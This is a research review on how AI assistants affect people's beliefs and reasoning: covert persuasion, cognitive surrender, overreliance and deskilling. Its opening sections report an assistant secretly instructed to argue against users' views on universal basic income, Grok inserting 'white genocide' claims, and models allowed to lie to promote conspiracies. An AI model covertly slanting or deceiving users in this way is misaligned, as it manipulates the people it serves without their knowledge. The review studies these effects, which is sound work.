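In the writing experiments, the researchers chose the subject, so participants always saw the slanted text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let people choose what to talk about in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. They wanted to know what a company could achieve by trying to influence users more discreetly.

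The researchers built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and they recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the assistant for four weeks to get used to it, and then 3,160 of them entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a version secretly instructed to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, when a topic like jobs or taxes offered a natural opening. Everyone else used the assistant without this instruction. The researchers randomly picked 632 people from this second group to have one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, and about four in five of them took part.

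The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday subjects, which gave persuasion a good chance of working. Eight weeks of covert persuasion still moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The covert version would have changed the result of a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (plausibly anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

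One reason for the small effect is that the assistant had few chances to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen it mention UBI. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's version, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered UBI. The secret instruction raised the share of people who met an argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on them was about

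0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. The arguments were also short, with the sentences mentioning UBI totaling about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for UBI saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but did not change their minds more.

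An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. With some participants, the assistant followed a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. It gave the rest a balanced account.

| What the chatbot did | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
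| Covertly mentioned UBI over eight weeks of ordinary use | 0.03 |
| Covertly slanted a discussion of social media | 0.17 |
| Openly argued about UBI in one conversation | 0.36 |

A covert slant had about five times the effect when people were discussing the subject, though the comparison is rough because the topics and instructions differed.

Users of the covert version were more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and tried to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or continue using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that tried this could lose customers, though the differences were small, at about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. People used the assistant just as much during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it.

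### Is it easier to weaken a belief than to strengthen it?

An assistant can also leave people on the same side of an issue but less sure of their view. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had people discuss a political issue with GPT-4, which reinforced their view, challenged it or stayed neutral. The researchers measured confidence straight after the conversation and again 10 to 21 days later, and 1,293 people completed both parts. GPT-4 lowered confidence by about 4 percentage points, and the effect lasted, but it raised confidence less reliably. An earlier account of the work, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, reported no strengthening.

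This result partly conflicts with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their political views. One possible explanation is that people who are already confident have little room to become more so. If someone's confidence starts at 85 out of 100, a chatbot can raise it by at most 15 points but lower it by up to 85.

Research on conspiracy theories fits that explanation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, so their belief could move either way. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower that belief. On average, arguments against the theory were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for it, although they produced more of the large changes. Simply instructing the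 models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

Lower confidence may be an improvement if people were too sure to begin with. But doubt about something true can do harm, for example if it leads someone to ignore a sound medical warning. Sevi and Mekik measured how confident people were but did not measure whether they were right.

### How long do the shifts last?

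Opinions drift back after a persuasive conversation, but not always completely:

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media test | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media test | 9 weeks | 16% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 5–10 months | about 14% |

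The studies covered different issues, so the rows don't show how a single effect changed over time. The remaining effect at nine weeks was too small to distinguish from zero. In the debating study, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When researchers offered people another chance to donate after four and a half months, the effect on charitable giving had also disappeared.

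In the social media test, most answers from people who had used the slanted version had returned to normal eight weeks later. But these people were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. They may have remembered a claim about the evidence after their general impression faded.

No one knows how long the effects of biased writing assistants last, because the experiments measured opinions only shortly after the task. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the UBI experiment, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

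### Could small shifts add up to a slow drift?

Small shifts build up only if enough of each one remains when the next occurs. Suppose a slanted assistant moves opinion by 1 point every eight weeks, and 16% of the total carries over each time, roughly as in the social media test. The total then levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.16), or about 1.2 points. If nothing faded, it would reach 13 points in two years. At the known rates of fading, occasional remarks are unlikely to cause a large drift in opinion unless repetition makes the effects last longer.

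The eight-week experiment is a weak test of whether repeated exposure strengthens the effect. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew, but most people in the covert group encountered the subject late or never, so they had little repeated exposure.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a small shift could matter in a close election. If a fifth of 5 million voters used the same assistant, a shift of one percentage point among them would change 10,000 votes. But the researchers expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people's opinions are firmer.

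Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence that AI's persuasive power has had an effect outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn this power into real influence. The lack of visible effects is a good reason to doubt that AI is already changing opinions dramatically, but it is weaker evidence against a shift of one or two points, which nobody would see without a control group.

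The experiment also leaves out people who ask about the subject themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 6% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would raise such a subject roughly every other week. If she asks about a ballot measure she has never heard of, the assistant doesn't have to find a way to bring it up, and its answer may be the only account she reads. Such answers can matter even when the assistant has no hidden motive. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic decisions, an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together.

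A slant that comes from training could also affect many subjects at once, whereas the secret instruction covered only one. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would have more chances to detect a broad slant, for example by checking whether an assistant starts giving more political answers to the same questions. This would work best for a sudden change, since a slant present from the start would be harder to detect without first agreeing on what a neutral answer looks like.

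Beliefs outside politics may be easier to change, since people often have less reason to defend them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer with no supporting argument. They changed their minds in about a third of the cases where the system disagreed with them, and working with a biased system made their own judgments more biased.

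Years of use could also make people more receptive to an assistant's views. In the UBI experiment, people who trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks when the covert persuasion began.

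## Do people stop checking the answers they are given?

The harm from a slanted or mistaken answer depends partly on whether people check it. In experiments that plant errors in an assistant's answers, people accept most of the wrong answers they get when they consult it, and they are more confident than people who work alone. Accepting answers unchecked can be reasonable, because someone who accepts every answer from a reliable assistant may be right more often than someone who works alone.

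### Handing over a task, a judgment or a belief

Cognitive offloading can be as simple as following a phone's directions instead of memorising a route. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish it from cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an assistant's answer with little or no scrutiny. Suppose two people ask an assistant which of two mortgages is cheaper. One knows what the answer depends on and checks that the assistant included the fees, so she has offloaded only the arithmetic. The other takes whichever mortgage the assistant names, surrendering the judgment as well. Their requests could be identical, so a chat log might not show the difference.

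Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a more lasting kind of dependence. In belief offloading, someone holds a belief mainly because an AI system endorsed it. They set out three conditions:

- The person adopts the belief at least partly because of the system's output.
- They reason from it or act on it.
- It persists and continues to guide them in other situations.

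In one of their examples, a user asks for help with wording a message about a partner's behaviour. If the assistant only drafts the message, the user has offloaded a writing task. But the assistant may also say that the partner was inconsiderate. The user then starts an argument because of this belief, bases later decisions about the relationship on it, and forms related beliefs about the partner. The user may feel throughout that the conclusion was their own.

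People have long believed things because a doctor or a newspaper told them. In a conceptual paper that reports no experiments, Guingrich and colleagues argue that AI differs from these sources because it generates and frames a claim instead of passing on a belief that someone else holds. The difference seems to be one of degree, since a newspaper columnist also frames claims. A researcher could test for belief offloading by checking whether people can give any reason for a belief besides the assistant's answer, and whether they drop the belief when the assistant changes its answer.

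### Do people open the sources?

Many assistants cite web pages, which should make their answers easier to check. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several assistants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, and users clicked on only about 12% of them. Most users were satisfied with the answers, even when the system's references were less accurate.

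Citations may reassure people who never open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people were more confident in their answers when the AI supplied sources. It also mentions other studies in which people often did not open the links.

Counting clicks on citations misses people who check elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered six questions with a chatbot and could also consult other web pages. Of these participants, 82 consulted other pages for every question and 63 never did. The average number of questions checked would hide this split.

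### Planted errors in puzzle questions

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could choose to consult an assistant based on GPT-4o as they worked on the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

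| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gave right answers | 71.0% |
| Assistant gave wrong answers | 31.5% |

Accuracy was about 25 points higher with the assistant than without it when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. These averages include puzzles on which people had the assistant but never consulted it. People were also more confident with the assistant (77%) than without it (65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

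The 80% figure probably overstates how often people surrendered their judgment. The planted errors were mistakes people tend to make on their own, and those without an assistant got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents before seeing the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of the harm because it compares people who saw wrong answers with people who saw none.

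In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71% when the assistant was right and 12% when it was wrong. A correct assistant more than made up for the lack of time, though people who chose to use it may have differed from those who didn't.

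In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, while other participants rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But when the assistant was wrong, they solved only 46% of the puzzles, compared with 64% without the assistant.

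Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Such quick feedback is also rare in ordinary life.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who did well on a short reasoning test, were less likely to follow them.

### When is it sensible not to check?

The figures from the first experiment give a rough idea of how reliable an assistant must be before it helps. If it is right a share p of the time, then

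average change in accuracy = 25 × p − 15 × (1 − p) = 40 × p − 15 percentage points

The assistant leaves average accuracy unchanged when it is right 37.5% of the time and raises it when it is right more often. When it is right 95% of the time, the net gain is 23 points. These numbers come from puzzles designed to trip people up and are only illustrative. On questions that most people can already answer, an assistant would have to be right much more than 37.5% of the time to help.

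In the example, people would do even better if they deferred more. Someone who copied every answer from an assistant that was right 95% of the time would solve 95% of the puzzles, compared with about 69% for people who used it as Shaw and Nave's participants did. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a system with a better record may be the best choice.

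Someone who copies every answer gets the remaining 5% of puzzles wrong and will probably not notice. In the third experiment, people's confidence did not differ clearly between puzzles the assistant got right and those it got wrong. Deferring to the assistant can therefore be sensible for each user and still leave errors that nobody catches, including errors that many users share.

Professionals may face the same trade-off. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) describes an Anthropic study with over 80,000 responses, in which nearly half of the lawyers mentioned running into AI's unreliability themselves. Lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI improved their decision-making. These are self-reports, but they suggest that someone can know an assistant makes mistakes and still have good reason to use it.

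### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still decline to rely on it, but in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people given AI advice rarely did. The researchers chose six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, so that following the AI could not be an efficient way to get the right answer. Language models are likely to make up such details because text on the internet rarely mentions them. The model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

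The most striking results come from different parts of the research, all without payment for accuracy:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" answers | 44% | 3% | Second experiment |
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Several experiments combined |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | Third experiment |

The largest fall is in the first row, which also counts blank answers and random typing. In the other experiments, unpaid participants declined to answer 17–36% of questions without AI and 1–6% with it.

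People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view.

Paying people for accuracy made a modest difference. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder beside every question. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. With payment, "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI, and from 32% to 41% among people without it. The researchers had predicted that payment would affect "I don't know" answers less among people with AI, but they found no clear sign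 of this.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and if assistants had usually given them correct facts before, it may have been reasonable to trust this one. Their mistake was not realizing that a language model might get a minor detail in a film wrong.

Better models make this kind of mistake less often. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right, though all three failed to identify the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy. The researchers did not test whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. If people do, most of the answers they give instead will be correct, and the harm will come from the few that are wrong.

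### Does it matter when people ask?

Someone who asks an assistant first has no view of their own to compare with its answer. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested whether this matters. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision.

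Some participants had a GPT-4o chatbot that could answer questions about the documents, either for the first third of the time, the last third or throughout. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments of their reliability, and lost points for mistakes such as invented claims.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
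|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, but among those given 30 minutes, people who had to begin alone scored about a point higher. Each difference at 30 minutes, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two time limits is very unlikely to be.

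People who started with the chatbot gained little from the extra 20 minutes. They added almost no arguments beyond those in the chatbot's replies, while people who started alone added about two. This was true even of those who lost access after the first third and then worked alone for 20 minutes. The chatbot's first replies may have narrowed their thinking. Wrong answers from the chatbot are unlikely to explain the lower scores, since Zhi and colleagues never saw it misrepresent a document in their tests.

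Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those without it, scoring 2.0 out of 7 compared with 3.0. They correctly judged the reliability of 34% of the documents, compared with 44%, although the researchers advise caution about that result. The two groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so people may not notice that they remember less and judge reliability less well when they ask a chatbot early.

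Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added an average of two points in its favour, and the chatbot had mentioned those points too. Shaw, who studied cognitive surrender with Nave, told Pillay that he always tries to "think first and then prompt".

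Zhi and colleagues cite similar results from other tasks. Explanations from a language model helped mathematics students most after they had tried a problem themselves, and writers' ideas were less original when they used a model throughout the task than when they used it only in the second half. When time is short, though, asking the model first may be better.

### Prompts that make people think first

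Explanations meant to help people judge an AI's answer can make them more likely to accept a wrong one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Designers have therefore tried "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they can accept an answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first.

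In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students on a data science course each wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. Half of the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

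Having to give reasons cut students' acceptance of flawed AI suggestions from 65% to 41%. They accepted sound suggestions about as often as students who didn't have to give reasons (86%, compared with 81%), so they had become more selective. All the students saw an on-screen warning that AI can make mistakes, but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

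The reasons were often shallow. One student accepted the made-up theory because "extra evidence" is "always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Among students who didn't simply accept everything, writing reasons raised the typical decision time from about two minutes to about five. The experiment covered a single class activity, and students might put less thought into their reasons if they had to write them every day.

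Such prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. Forcing was particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Such people were also more prone to cognitive surrender in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

The kind of question used to prompt people to check an AI's work also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and combining the two kinds did not help.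 But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company relying on users' opinions could choose the less effective prompt.

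## Does regular use weaken people's own reasoning?

Accepting a wrong answer from an assistant harms people immediately, but regular use might also leave them less able to reason on their own. People often conflate three claims about this: that they learn less when an assistant does the work, that they give up sooner just after losing access to it, and that they lose skills they already had.

Learning less, losing a skill and not using a skill are different effects, and each needs different evidence. Suppose a student who practises with AI scores 40 on a statistics test before a course and 60 after it, while similar classmates who practised without AI reach 70. She has learned less than she could have, but she hasn't lost anything. To show that she lost a skill, a researcher would need to see her own score fall, for example from 70 to 60. If she scored 60 because she left blank some questions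 she could have answered, she may do better next time. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) makes a similar point about fact-checking. If people who have used AI do worse than people who practised without it, this alone doesn't show that their skills have declined.

### Learning less when the assistant does the work

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest experiments on learning, with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a GPT-4 assistant that would give them the answers, some with a version that gave hints instead, and some without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the assistant that gave answers raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable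 effect on exam scores. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school looking only at practice scores might have concluded that both tools greatly improved learning.

André Barcaui (2025) used a much longer gap, giving 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied either with unrestricted ChatGPT or by traditional methods. The ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower, and a brief loss of motivation can't easily explain a difference measured six weeks later. A blog post, *the word permanent isnt in the paper* (2026), gives the effect size as d = 0.68, meaning the gap between the group averages was 0.68 times the spread of individual scores. It adds that the participants were business students in Brazil learning about AI, so the result may not apply to other subjects or ways of using ChatGPT.

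Experienced workers can also learn less when they use AI for something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. On a later quiz without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the other half (d = 0.74). They also weren't clearly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn this skill.

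Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all their code and averaged 39%. Another two also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Seven people asked only about concepts and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may simply have been more interested in learning.

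Fan found the same pattern across other experiments. People tend to learn less when they hand over the thinking, and can learn more when they keep doing it themselves. In one trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised their scores when they later worked without it. In another, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. But Fan warns that researchers have randomised only whether people get a tool or which one they get, not how much of the thinking they do, so it is likely but unproven that the division of work explains the different results.

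### Months and years of schoolwork

The Turkish students took each exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice before it, and the programmers took their quiz straight after the tasks, so neither experiment could show what months of use would do. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7–12 in a county in central China. By June 2025, about 80% of the students said they used generative AI, and they reported when they had started. The researchers compared how results changed among users and among students who had never used it:

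effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher, and a typical assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. About 81% of users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest non-users and still got high marks, so they seemed to be having AI do it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got about the same exam scores as them.

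The loss was smaller at first on high school and university entrance exams. Users scored about 7% lower on average, and the loss reached 18–24% only after about two years of use. These exams cover several years of material, so the gap would widen as students study more of it with AI. This pattern suggests that students never properly learned the material rather than forgot it.

Students decided for themselves whether to use AI, which makes the cause less certain. A teenager who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had almost identical results beforehand, and that only five non-users had such a large fall in exam scores over six months. Loss of interest alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the fall is so large, at 1.4 standard deviations (about half that when measured within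 single subjects), that researchers should check whether it occurs elsewhere.

The two-year estimate is less certain, because it depends on students who started by mid-2023, when few people in the county used AI. The harm may be shrinking, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting. Five months of use lowered exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 but about 16% in mid-2025.

Fan reports similar signs from an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, where they could presumably still use AI.

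Fan also describes a randomised trial that followed 329 students for a semester, but it compared types of AI feedback and measured whether students revised their work. Students who got specific instructions had about three times the odds of revising as those who got only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know how to act on the prompts, so leaving more of the thinking to students doesn't always help.

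### Giving up after the assistant disappears

The strongest evidence on persistence comes from three experiments with 1,222 people, reported by Grace Liu and colleagues in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

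The other two experiments followed the same plan, and the results all come from the last three problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

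The first experiment probably overestimated the harm. To limit the study to people who could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. This rule and a test of attention removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the worst case, this could explain the whole gap. If the 43 had stayed in and solved none of the last three problems, the group without AI would have averaged about 54%, no better than the AI group.

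The second experiment fixed this problem. All 667 participants first tried three easy fractions without help, and the researchers left out those who solved none. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave people without AI a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the assistant did, so both groups experienced a change. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

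The evidence that people give up sooner is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. The third experiment found a clear difference in skipping, but that experiment was much smaller than the second. Because a skipped problem counts as unsolved, giving up could account for up to about half of the gap in problems solved in each experiment. Missed practice may explain much of the rest, since people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves.

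In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the three easy fraction problems at the start.

This doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the harm. Another 37 people had the assistant but said they didn't use it, and they solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. Neither group had help from AI, so the 37 were probably already better at fractions or more motivated, though the easy fractions didn't show this. People who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers in the same way. The same uncertainty affects *How AI Assistance Affects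 Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles. Those who had chosen to use AI got 3.42 items right per minute when they later worked without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so their study doesn't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. People may also be less willing to give up when a grade or a job depends on the result. But someone who uses an assistant all day may have little time to readjust to working alone.

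### Losing skills people already had

The best-known evidence that AI can erode existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unaided examinations. In the three months afterwards, that rate fell to 22.4%, as Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

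If the doctors really became that much worse at finding adenomas, some patients could develop cancers that an earlier examination would have prevented. But the two groups of patients differed. For example, 62% were women before the AI arrived and 55% afterwards. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou suspects there are others they didn't account for. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes or a longer trend could explain the result.

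The Polish centres kept the AI system, so the study couldn't show what happens when doctors stop using one. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested this in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

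| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before, so the doctors don't seem to have lost skill or learned much from it.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out a moderate loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors gained practice over the roughly two years of the trial, which could have hidden some harm. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things. Together, they make a loss of skill plausible but far from established.

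Studies of other kinds of work have also had mixed results. Trattner describes research on automated cockpits in which pilots' rarely practised skills faded, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures. But he also cites an experiment in which people made better decisions with AI and were no worse when they lost it. Tsipursky mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with AI's help. People may lose a skill mainly when they stop using it for a long time, which short experiments can't show.

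### Why brain recordings and surveys count for less

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded students' brain activity as they wrote essays. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students who used AI showed less activity in brain networks associated with creativity and cognitive control. They also remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it.

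These results are weak evidence of lasting harm. Liu and colleagues count the study among those with small samples. More importantly, we would expect people's brains to do less work on an essay when AI writes part of it, just as they would on a long sum when using a calculator. The recordings don't show that the students became less able to write an essay alone. Their poor memory of the text is more informative, but only about how well they absorbed that essay.

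A single survey can't show whether using AI weakens people's thinking or whether people who already think less critically use AI more. Michael Gerlich (2025) found weaker critical thinking among people who used AI more often. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand things and less critical thinking. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that using AI changes these habits, but students who care less about understanding a subject may be more likely to hand their work to AI.

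Students may also misjudge their own thinking, as people using a chatbot seemed to in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues. Detailed records of behaviour avoid this problem, but they don't necessarily show what caused the behaviour. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones in a way that fits AI use, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the change.

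### Is it harmful to lose a skill that a tool supplies?

Many drivers who use satellite navigation would struggle to plan a route with a paper map, but this rarely harms them. The tool almost always works, a wrong turn usually adds only a few minutes, and even a driver who is bad at navigation can tell when she has arrived at the wrong place. If AI takes over similar skills, people can spend the time on something more useful.

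Shen and Tamkin accept this for some programming skills. They left code-writing out of their quiz because a programmer who forgets the exact wording of a command can easily look it up. But they argue that people must be able to read code, find its errors and understand the main concepts to supervise code written by AI. Programmers who had used the assistant scored lower than those who hadn't, and the gap was largest on finding errors. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, also says that people will need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

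Losing a skill to a tool matters more when people need that skill to notice the tool's mistakes. A driver who forgets how to read a map still notices almost all of a navigation app's errors eventually, but someone who becomes worse at judging evidence will catch fewer of an assistant's mistakes. If she used to miss half of them and now misses 90%, the assistant has to make 44% fewer mistakes to leave her no worse off. Assistants may well improve that much, but until they do, she will believe more false things and probably won't notice.

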